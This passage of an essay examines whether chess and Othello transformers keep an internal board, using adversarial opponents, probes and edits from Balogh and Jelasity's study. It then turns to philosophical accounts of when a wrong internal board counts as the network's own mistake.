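| Illegal-move search | The one after which the network gives the highest probability to a single illegal reply |
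| Probe-error search | The one that maximises the probe's loss on the resulting board |
| Unlikely moves | The one to which the network gives the lowest probability |
| Random moves | Any, chosen at random |
| Likely moves | The one to which the network gives the highest probability |

With $M(b \mid s)$ for the network's probability of move $b$ after the list $s$, the illegal-move search plays

$$a^* = \underset{a \in W(s)}{\arg\max}\; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa).$$

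One opponent was always the strongest. Playing only legal moves, it led the next-move network trained on 10 million random games into an illegal move in 97.2 percent of their contests, although the network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.14 percent of the time on test games.

### What counts as a failure

Balogh and Jelasity count any invalid output as a failure, including a prediction that the game is over when it is not. Their appendix gives separate rates for illegal moves and false endings, but the two do not add up to the total. The table shows the figures for the same network, with the remainder in its own column.

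| Opponent | All failures | Illegal moves | False endings | Remainder | Average number of moves after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move search | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 2.5% | 51.5 |
| Probe-error search | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% | 2.5% | 43.9 |
| Unlikely moves | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 96.7 |
| Random moves | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 41.6% | 106.5 |
| Likely moves | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 2.0% | 46.7 |

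The remaining failures are probably outputs that are not moves at all, which the researchers list as a separate type of error. They are common only against the two opponents whose games run long, which suggests that most of them happen near or beyond the 150-move limit of the training games.

Many of the networks become unreliable abruptly once a game passes that limit. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks have no abstract board representation that is independent of the length of the game. A simpler explanation is that these networks learn a separate vector for each place in the list, and training never adjusts the vectors for places it does not reach. A network could track the board well up to move 150 and fail soon afterwards because its input then includes untrained vectors. Balogh and Jelasity suspect something similar. They trained another 24 networks of the LLaMA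 design, which encodes places by rotating vectors instead, and found that some of these could still predict legal moves beyond the limit.

Half of the failures under the illegal-move search are false endings, in which the network predicts that the game is over when it isn't. In a random game, the network has to divide its probability among many moves, so checkmate can be its top prediction even at a fairly low probability. For example, if it gives checkmate 25 percent and each of ten movable pieces 7.5 percent, checkmate ranks first even though the network gives 75 percent to the game continuing.

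The network therefore made illegal moves in 44.5 percent of games against the search opponent. It made about 26 replies per game. At its usual error rate, about 3.5 percent of games that long would contain an illegal move, so the search makes such games more than ten times as common. The random opponent hardly raises the rate. Its games are longer, so the same calculation predicts illegal moves in about 7 percent of them, and the measured figure is 9.3 percent.

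### Why the Lichess network looks safer

The next-move network trained on Lichess games seems much harder to lead into illegal moves. The illegal-move search succeeded against it in 38 to 39 percent of contests, and random moves succeeded in 10.7 percent. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this network concentrates its probability on a few strong moves and so steers the game back towards familiar positions.

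The Lichess network also plays shorter games. Against random moves, its games lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the network trained on 10 million random games, presumably because it soon checkmates its opponent. It played an illegal move in 4.9 percent of these games, over about 25 replies each, or roughly 0.2 percent per reply. The network trained on random games had almost the same rate per reply, so the Lichess network is no more reliable at playing legal moves against a random opponent. Its shorter games give it fewer chances to play an illegal move, and they seldom reach the length limit.

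Many of the network's failures are also good predictions of human games. When the opponent played the moves that the network found most likely, the network failed in 28.7 percent of contests. It made an illegal move in only 3 percent of contests, while in 21.2 percent it made a false ending, meaning that it ended the game before the rules required. About 70 percent of the Lichess games also end early, usually right after a blunder. The researchers count a false ending as a rule violation, but a human player may resign at any time. Imitation of the training games can explain these failures without any error in the internal board.

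Balogh and Jelasity replaced the opening with random legal moves to take the networks away from familiar play. The table shows the share of contests in which two Lichess networks failed.

| Opening | Next-move network, illegal-move search | Next-move network, random moves | Network trained with a probe, illegal-move search | Network trained with a probe, random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 38–39% | 10.7% | about 35% | 7.5% |
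| 20 random moves | 66.7% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 22.1% |
| 40 random moves | 78.5% | 36.0% | 73.5% | 27.2% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% | 49.5% | 79.7% | 34.3% |

The researchers conclude that the networks have not captured the abstract rules by which one position leads to the next. The training-games reading predicts such a rise, but Walker and Lyons's experiment suggests that the internal board may also become less accurate after random openings. Some of the rise may also come from longer openings rather than unfamiliar positions, since Balogh and Jelasity did not test 60-move openings from human games. One of Walker and Lyons's largest networks, which updates a running summary after each move, got 98.7 percent of positions entirely right in random games of human length but 61.2 percent in full-length random games.

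### Illegal moves on the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether wrong boards explain the illegal moves by checking whether each illegal move from the probe-error search was legal on the decoded board. The table gives the share that were legal on that board, along with the average number of wrong squares on the decoded board in ordinary test games.

| Training games | Next move | Wrong squares | Next move, with probe | Wrong squares | Distribution | Distribution, with probe |
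|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 38.6% | 10.1 | 36.5% | 1.1 | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| Random, 2 million | 27.9% | 5.3 | 10.7% | under 0.1 | 32.8% | 25.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 14.4% | 2.9 | 5.1% | under 0.1 | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| High-quality, 500,000 | 30.5% | 6.3 | 25.8% | 0.8 | 51.4% | 57.5% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 18.1% | 2.3 | 3.4% | under 0.1 | 12.4% | 18.4% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 19.3% | 1.9 | 2.3% | under 0.1 | 9.3% | 14.2% |

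The shares range from 2.3 to 57.5 percent. The researchers describe them in the caption as the share of illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board, but in the text as the share that are also illegal there. The caption must be right, because the researchers conclude from the low figures that the opponent does not succeed by misleading the probe. If the text were right, a figure of 2.3 percent would mean that nearly all the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board, which would support the opposite conclusion.

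The probe trained together with the Lichess next-move network gets nearly every square right in ordinary games. When the decoded board is right, the same moves are illegal on it as on the true board, so close to 100 percent of illegal moves should be illegal on both.

In the networks trained on the larger sets, most illegal moves do not fit the decoded board. An incorrect internal board could still explain these moves if the networks use a different board from the one the probe reads. Otherwise, the networks either apply the rules incorrectly or produce the moves without using a board. The evidence is less clear for the networks trained on 500,000 games, because between a quarter and more than half of their illegal moves do fit the decoded board.

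Balogh and Jelasity do not report how often such matches would happen by chance. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, for example, White has 71 illegal moves, excluding castling, that follow the moving piece's pattern. If the decoded board lacked the pawn on g2, two of them, the bishop's moves from f1 to g2 and h3, would look legal. A network whose errors were unrelated to the decoded board would then produce a match about once in 36 errors. With ten wrong squares, chance matches would be much more common.

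On the smallest random set, the share of matches is almost the same with about one wrong square per board (36.5 percent) as with ten (38.6 percent). Chance could plausibly explain much of the second figure, but the first looks too high to be mostly chance, which suggests that some of this network's illegal moves and decoding errors have a common source. The evidence is limited because the opponent steers toward positions where the probe does badly, so the boards in this test probably had more wrong squares than the averages.

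In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave the moves of a game to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general language model, and had it write out the board. They then measured how often a four-move continuation that was legal on its board was also legal on the true one. The score fell from about 0.6 to 0.015 as the games grew from 5 to 50 moves, but this was still well above the baseline of about 0.0008 for random boards. Random boards would set too low a baseline for decoded chess boards, which differ from the true board in only a few squares. A fairer baseline would be the share of random illegal moves from the same positions that are legal on the same decoded boards.

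### The opponent that attacks the probe

Balogh and Jelasity also argue from the probe-error search's low success rate. If the network chose its moves from the decoded board, an opponent that makes this board less accurate should cause many failures. Yet for all twelve networks trained on random games, the search caused fewer failures than random moves did. An appendix rules out the simple explanation that the search fails to lower the probe's accuracy.

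The probe-error search caused illegal moves more often than random play did in eleven of the twelve networks, although its games were shorter. Against the next-move network trained on 2 million games, for instance, it caused illegal moves in 38.5 percent of games, compared with 29.8 percent for random play. Random play had done better when all failures were counted largely because it led to other kinds of failure, probably by prolonging the games.

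The network therefore tends to play illegal moves in the same positions that are hard for the probe. This does not show that one error causes the other. The opponent that plays unlikely moves, which does not use the probe, led all twelve networks into illegal moves in even more contests. Its games also lasted longer, so the two opponents may draw illegal moves at about the same rate per reply.

### Training with a probe and comparing gradients

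Training a network jointly with a probe makes the decoded board much more accurate but has little effect on illegal moves. On the smallest random set, joint training cut the number of wrong squares from 10.1 to 1.1, while the top-1 illegal rate rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.9 percent. On the largest random set, the illegal-move search succeeded in 97.6 percent of contests with the probe and 97.2 percent without it. If the network chose its moves from the board in its last layer, a more accurate board there should have reduced its errors.

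Balogh and Jelasity call the effect of the probe negligible, which fits most of their results but not those for the Lichess next-move networks after 60 random moves. There, the network trained with a probe failed less often against all five opponents than the one trained without it. Against random moves, the failure rates were 34.3 and 49.5 percent. With only one network of each kind, the difference could be due to chance in training.

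They then compared gradients. Let $x$ be the 768 numbers that both the probe and the move prediction take as input, $\mathcal{L}_B$ the probe's loss and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the loss on the next token. The gradients

$$g_B = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_B, \qquad g_M = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_M$$

show which changes to $x$ would affect each loss most. If both tasks relied on the same information, one might expect the gradients to point in similar directions. The average cosine distance over 10,000 games was between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means that the gradients are at right angles. The researchers conclude that the two tasks use independent parts of the representation.

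Nearly right angles are expected by default in a space this large. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ in size, positive or negative. The average cosines here range from 0 to 0.034. Random directions would average much closer to zero over 10,000 games, so the largest of these values suggest a slight but real alignment.

A network that chose its moves from a perfect board could also produce nearly perpendicular gradients. For ordinary next-move prediction, $g_M = U^{\top}(q - y)$, where $U$ converts $x$ into a score for each token, $q$ contains the predicted probabilities and $y$ marks the token that came next. In a random game, $y$ depends on a random choice among the legal moves, which cannot be predicted from the board. The probe's gradient depends only on its remaining errors about the squares, so there is little reason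 to expect the two gradients to align.

### What a last-layer probe can miss

In their abstract, Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the extracted boards have no causal role in predicting the next move in most of their models. The evidence supports this for the board they decoded, but a network could still use a board in its middle layers to predict moves.

One linear step separates the last layer from the predicted probabilities. Whether a rook can reach a square depends on the rook, its destination and every square in between. A linear step cannot combine these conditions, so if the network applies the rules to a board, it must do so before that step. The board in the last layer may be left over from earlier layers, or may be there only because training with a probe rewards it. Edits to the middle layers changed the predicted moves of other networks trained on Lichess games, whereas Karvonen's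 edit of the last layer had almost no effect.

The probe also reads the board only once per turn, just before the network outputs the starting square of its move. If the network outputs the square of a bishop that has a legal move and then a destination blocked by a pawn, the error occurs one token later, when the network may represent the board differently.

The researchers' probes label pieces as white or black, not as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. The researchers acknowledge that this labeling is harder for a probe to learn but say their accuracies match or exceed Karvonen's. That is true of the probes trained together with the networks, but the separate probe on the Lichess next-move network gets about 1.9 squares wrong per board, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for Karvonen's probes on middle layers.

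Another appendix compares the legal moves on the true board, the legal moves on the decoded board, and the moves to which the network gives at least 1 percent probability. The legal moves on the decoded board match those on the true board much better than the network's moves do. This is weak evidence in the case of networks trained on expert games, because they give little probability to bad legal moves anyway, but that explanation doesn't apply to networks trained on random games.

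The types of error also don't show whether the cause was a wrong board or a misapplied rule. Compared with the other opponents, the illegal-move search more often produced errors that could have either cause. Networks trained on random games or with the distribution objective erred mostly on king moves, whose legality depends on which squares the opponent attacks.

None of these experiments edits the network's internal board state. Other researchers could now do so, because Balogh and Jelasity (2026) released all 48 networks and 24 separate probes in *chess-models*. One test would be to train probes on the middle layers, select the illegal moves that are legal on the board decoded from those layers, correct the wrong squares inside the network, and check whether it then plays a legal move.

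### Chess networks that are given the position

A network that receives the position directly does not have to track the board, so tracking errors cannot explain its illegal moves. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, studied a transformer of this kind with about 270 million weights. Its input is a line of text that gives the pieces on each row, the side to move, the castling rights, any possible en passant capture and the move counters, but not the earlier moves. The researchers trained it on about 525 million positions from Lichess games, each labelled with the move that Stockfish rated best.

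The training data excluded every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network was then tested on such positions and on others even less familiar to it.

| Test positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles and positions from games | 100% |
| Puzzles of the kinds removed from training | 99.6% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% |
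| Game positions with two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% |
| Starting positions of Chess960, which shuffles the back row | 96.45% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% |
| Invented boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% |

Mészáros and colleagues infer that the network has learnt rules it can apply to new boards. In a later version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* (2026), they describe its rule-following as robust and its strategy as more limited. The results make it plausible that networks given only moves fail after random openings partly because they lose track of the board.

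But some errors remain even when the network does not have to track the board. In all four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles, the network moved a pinned piece and exposed its own king to check. It made this error in 4 of the 342 positions that contained a pinned piece. The early chess networks of Toshniwal and colleagues also often ignored checks, and a correct internal board would not necessarily have prevented those errors.

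The contrast with the networks that see only moves is also smaller than it first appears. The perfect score on ordinary positions comes from 2,000 tests. The Lichess next-move network's top-ranked move is illegal 0.15 percent of the time, and a network with that error rate would make about three errors in 2,000 tests and would make none about 5 percent of the time. In full games of Chess960, the network of Mészáros and colleagues made illegal moves 0.64 percent of the time. At that rate, a network making 35 moves per game would make at least one illegal move in about one game in five.

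This network also fails to meet the definition of soundness, and no opponent has searched for its weaknesses. It is three times as large as Balogh and Jelasity's networks, and it learnt from Stockfish's choices instead of human moves. Its legal play therefore doesn't show that their networks fail because of board tracking. A clearer test would be to train two networks of the same size on the same games, one on positions and one on lists of moves, and run the illegal-move search against both. If the search succeeded about as often against the network given positions, most of the failures would come from misapplying the rules.

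## When a wrong board is the network's own mistake

A board can differ from the position in a game without being wrong about it. For example, a chess set sitting on a shelf is not wrong about a game being played across town. But if someone is moving its pieces to follow that game by phone, a pawn on the wrong square is a mistake, even if the pieces are arranged the same way in both cases.

Most philosophical accounts include some version of three further conditions for a wrong board to be the network's own mistake. The state must represent something specific, such as a white disc on D5 and not just a crowded centre. The system must use the state as a representation of that thing, for instance to determine whether a line through D5 encloses any discs. Some standard must also make a mismatch count as a failure, as the wish to follow the phone game does for the chess set.

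These conditions matter for correct boards too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sums up a common view as "no possibility of misrepresentation, no representing". If nothing could make a network's board false, its agreement with the real board on 99.5 percent of squares would be a correlation, not an accurate representation.

### Why correlation is not enough

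A probe shows that activations correlate with the board. In his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation", the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that such links leave no room for error. Feser (2010) retells one of Dretske's examples, in which a doorbell rings because of a fault. In the sense in which smoke means fire, this ring doesn't mean that someone is at the door, because nobody is there. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which uses Othello-GPT as a case study, notes that carrying information in Dretske's sense requires truth, so a state that only carried information could never misrepresent anything. Looser statistical notions of information allow exceptions, but they don't by themselves make those exceptions mistakes.

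Dretske's solution appeals to function. People still take the faulty ring to mean that someone has pushed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. His formula also applies to Othello. Let $d$ be the part of the activations from which a probe reads D5. A "white" reading means that D5 is white if the function of $d$ is to indicate what is on D5, and it does this partly by taking the value read as "white" when D5 is white. Because $d$ keeps this function even when it takes the wrong value, the reading can be false.

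People gave the doorbell its function, but nobody assigned one to $d$, so its function would have to come from training. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, objects that Dretske's appeal to learning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible. The E1 neuron that Lin and colleagues studied illustrates this difficulty. It pushed E2 and E3 towards the player who had just taken E1, which was wrong in 7 of 44 test games. But one could equally say that the neuron stands for "E1 just taken, E2 and E3 filled", which was true in all 44 games.

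This is a version of philosophy's disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes as the problem of how a state can have a definite content when errors also cause it. If seeing a horse on a dark night can also cause the thought of a cow, that thought might mean "cow or horse" and never be wrong.

Asking why training kept the neuron helps to narrow down what it represents. Pushing E2 and E3 towards the player who took E1 improves the prediction only when those discs have flipped, so the 37 successes, more than the seven misfires, explain why training kept the neuron. But the neuron adds only one term to a sum, and training may have set its strength to allow for the misfires. The total for E2, after every contributing layer has acted, is the clearer candidate for a mistake.

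### A chess machine that builds the wrong board

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, starts from error and uses a chess program as the main example. The program stores positions as a matrix of squares and pieces. To evaluate a sequence of moves, it should build a matrix for the resulting position, but it builds one for a different position, which is a stalemate. It therefore rejects a move that would not lead to stalemate.

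Cummins separates the content of the matrix, the position it depicts, from its target, the position the program needed at that point. An error is a mismatch between the two. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, restates the example in terms of purpose and isomorphism, here a square-by-square match between matrix and position. The matrix matches the stalemate perfectly, but its purpose on that occasion was to match another position.

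The same internal board can therefore be right in one game and wrong in another. For example, if a network represents the same board, with D5 white, for the two Othello openings whose boards differ only in the colour of D5, it is right about one game and wrong about the other.

In Cummins's program, the design determines the target. A programmer creates a variable for the current position, and the rest of the program treats that variable's value as the current position. Othello-GPT has no such labelled variable, so the way the network works has to determine its target.

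*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) offers a theory of representation that does not need a designer. The theory applies to internal states that have exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in internal processes, where the relations and processes both serve some task or function. Learning can stabilise such functions, and so can natural selection. For Othello, the relation would be the link between activations and discs, the process would be the computation from discs to moves, and the task would be to predict the next move.

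Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns similar ideas into tests for language models. To represent a property, the activations must carry information about it, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property. Probes address the first requirement, and successful edits of the board address the second. Researchers can also use these edits to produce false boards at will.

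*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's third requirement, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success and failure. In Othello, for example, a network can have the right board and misapply a rule, or have D5 wrong and still find every legal move. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also considers the requirement redundant for its own purposes. These objections concern how to recognise a representation, and anyone who calls a particular disc wrong still needs a standard for doing so.

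### Three standards for one wrong disc

Suppose the random-game network represents D5 as white after C4, C5, B6, B5, C6, D7. Black has the same nine legal moves on this board as on the true one, so the network can still predict perfectly. Whether it has made a mistake depends on whether it is judged by the accuracy of its board or of its predictions.

By the rules of Othello, the disc is black and the network is wrong. Beckmann and Queloz mention a philosophical view on which assessment by third parties is enough to make a state correct or incorrect, and anyone who knows the rules can assess this one. But the rules determine only what is on D5, not why this part of the network ought to match it. They also don't settle what is correct for the network trained on both Othello and NoMidFlip, since E3 may be white in one game and black in the other after the same moves.

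The training objective gives a reason to think that an internal state has a function. Beckmann and Queloz follow Mollo and Millière, who argue that training selects internal states for their effects much as evolution selects traits. But training rewards only the prediction of moves, so a white D5 does not raise the loss until a later prediction depends on it. If Black plays A5 and the network still represents D5 as white, it should spread its probability over seven replies, two of them (B3 and D3) illegal, and its loss is $\ln(7/5) \approx 0.34$ higher than it would be on the correct board.

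This later loss can also train the activations at D7, because attention lets later moves draw on them. If the network takes the colour of D5 from those activations, training has pushed them to represent it correctly. If it works out the colour again from the list of moves, the error at D7 may not raise the loss even later. One could test this by changing the colour of D5 in the activations at D7, adding the move A5, and checking whether the probabilities of B3 and D3 change.

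Cummins warns against defining the target as whatever the system needs in order to succeed, because a system can succeed through a mistake. The chess program might reject a bad move only because it has misrepresented the consequences. Similarly, a network trained on expert games might predict better on average if its internal board were biased towards familiar positions. A standard based only on loss would then count the false board as correct.

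The third possible standard is how later layers use the state. In the random-game network, the neurons that detect enclosed lines would support F5 with either colour on D5, but the length of the enclosed line would differ. Later layers use the state as the colour of D5, and here that colour is wrong.

A state's use cannot determine its content by itself, though. Cummins argues that if a state's content consists of its effects, we can no longer explain those effects by saying that the state was false. Content and use therefore have to be kept separate. Correlation over many games can show that a certain direction represents a white disc, while its use by later layers shows that the network is now applying it to D5. The representation is then wrong because the disc on D5 is black.

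| Wrong square | Verdict by the rules | Verdict by the training objective | Verdict by later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| D5 white instead of black, in the middle layers of the random-game network | Error | No cost for the next move; an error if later predictions draw on it | Error if the line detectors read D5 |
| E2 white instead of black in the invented position, which makes F1 look legal | Error | Error if it raises the probability of F1 | Error if the line detectors read E2 |
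| Any disc in the last two layers of Hazineh and colleagues' network, where edits did not change the moves | Error | No known cost | No error |
| A square in the last layer of a chess network trained together with a board probe | Error | Error, because the probe's loss penalises it | No error unless the moves depend on it |

The most defensible standard combines the rules, training and later use. The rules determine what is on the square, training explains why the state has a function, and later use shows what that function is. This is close to Shea's account. Under this standard, a white D5 in the middle layers is the network's own mistake if later layers read that square, even though it does no immediate harm. The standard doesn't cover a square that only the researchers' probe reads.

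### A state that stands only for the legal moves

A sceptic can accept that the network has a representation and deny that it stands for the board. On this rival description, the activations stand only for the legal set. Let $\hat B$ be the board that a probe decodes, $B$ the true board and $V$ the rule that gives the legal moves. The two descriptions then disagree about when the network is wrong:

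$$\text{board content: } \hat B \neq B, \qquad \text{legal-set content: } V(\hat B) \neq V(B).$$

A white D5 is an error if the network's internal state represents the board, but not if it represents the set of legal moves. The second view has some appeal because the training objective directly rewards predicting legal moves, and because Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuned networks tended to group boards that allow the same moves.

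Dretske discussed a similar ambiguity in marine bacteria. Their internal magnets align them with the Earth's magnetic field, which in the northern hemisphere leads them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that harms them. A bar magnet can lead them up to the surface. The internal magnets are then working correctly if their function is to indicate the direction of the surrounding field, but are wrong if it is to indicate where there is little oxygen. These two directions usually coincide, so one needs unusual cases or knowledge of the mechanism to determine which function the magnets have.

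Edits to single squares provide such cases for Othello. Nanda and colleagues got the predicted moves to fit the altered board by adding one fixed direction to the network's activations for each square and its new content. A white disc on E2 makes F1 legal in the invented position, but in other positions it would allow or exclude different moves. One direction can have all these effects if it represents the disc and later layers compute the legal moves. If the network encoded only the set of legal moves, the edit would have to differ from position to position.

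The sceptic can reply that these edits mostly involved discs that matter to the legal moves, so they reveal little about discs that don't. Editing two discs, first separately and then together, would meet this objection. On the true board after D7, changing either C5 or D5 to white leaves all nine legal moves in place. Changing both leaves row 5 with four white discs and no black one, so A5 and F5 become illegal and only seven moves remain. If the network represents each disc, neither edit alone should change its predicted moves, but both together should remove A5 and F5. There is no reason to expect this if it represents only the set of legal moves. Li and colleagues did not run this test, because they edited one square at a time. Baldwin came closer by replacing whole boards, and the network then mostly predicted the new board's legal moves.

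The legal-set description may still be right for the last layers, where the network has largely converted discs into moves and editing the discs has no effect. A state can therefore stand for different things in different layers. Even if a probe can still recover D5's colour after layer eight, the network may not be using it there.

The rival description also rules out harmless mistakes. In *More about Error*, a chapter of the same book, Cummins separates how inaccurate a representation is from how serious the error is. A field mouse may be better off with a quick system that often mistakes crows for hawks than with a slower, more accurate one. Likewise, a white D5 can still be an error even if it does no harm until Black plays A5.

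Cummins also distinguishes forced errors, which occur when a system has no way to represent the truth, from unforced ones. A network with only one internal state for all boards with the same legal moves would make forced errors about D5 if its target were the board, but the same state would be correct if its target were the set of legal moves. In the random-game network, edits can set single discs even on boards that no legal game reaches, so the network has the means to represent D5 as black, and representing it as white would be an unforced error. A chess network that represented only the 64 squares would make forced errors about castling rights.

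### Two verdicts on Othello-GPT

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that Othello-GPT has "dynamic state-of-the-world understanding", meaning that it updates an internal model as the situation changes. They defend this against a sceptic who compares the board to a jet stream in a climate model. A suitable classifier could find the jet stream in the model's numbers, even if no variable stands for it.

They give three answers. Linear probes can read the board, so its format is simple. The directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so the format resembles the board's layout. And editing the internal board changes the network's moves, so the network uses it. The third answer is the strongest, because a board could have a simple format without the network using it. Beckmann and Queloz tested the resemblance by projecting the probe directions onto two dimensions, which reproduced the grid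 of rows and columns. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses this arrangement, and that Li and colleagues saw a weaker version of it even with probes trained on random projections of the moves. On Shea's theory, a correspondence gives a system's states their content only if the system exploits it.

Their account allows for errors in principle. If a state has the function of representing one thing, activating it for another counts as an error. But in the Othello case, they trace the network's lapses to simpler heuristics that may take over late in the game, which is closer to the no-board reading than to the wrong-board reading. They do not discuss cases where the network continues to use a false board. They take the broad saliency maps of the championship network as a sign that it relates squares to one another, but they don't weigh this against its six wrong squares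 per board.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, allows for more imperfection. On this account, a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model that tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model to the thing, and the system can derive the property from the model. Understanding comes in degrees, and a model can misrepresent some features and still be adequate for its purpose. Freeborn describes Othello-GPT's board model as "accurate-but-imperfect" and concludes that the network understands both the game and the state of the board.

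Freeborn treats the legal moves and the board as separate properties, so a network that has the D5 disc wrong may understand the legal moves fully and the board slightly less well. Freeborn also says that probes fitted after training are the researcher's tools and not part of the system, so a probe's misreading is not the network's mistake. But the account doesn't settle which standard makes a wrong disc an error. It mentions theories based on information, function and useful patterns, and requires only that some such theory allow for systematic error.

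Freeborn's test for memorisation shows how far the verdict extends. If a change leaves the property of interest as it was, the system's prediction should also stay about the same:

$$\hat p(S,\omega) \approx \hat p(S,\pi(\omega)).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the prediction of system $S$, $\omega$ is the original situation and $\pi(\omega)$ is the changed one. In Othello, $\pi$ could replace one list of moves with another that leads to the same board. The random-game network passed Vafa and colleagues' version of this comparison almost perfectly. The championship network failed it, though perhaps only because it favors some legal moves over others. We therefore cannot assume that the conclusion about the first network also holds for the second.

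*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) examines the AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that the Othello results show language models building world models, which Ng links to a qualified form of understanding. The paper accepts the edits as evidence that the network acquired a board representation in training and that this representation plays a role in prediction. But using one acquired model doesn't show that a system can acquire another, and calling the representation a "world model" doesn't show it either. An error about D5 can therefore be the network's own mistake even if the network couldn't learn the board of a new game.
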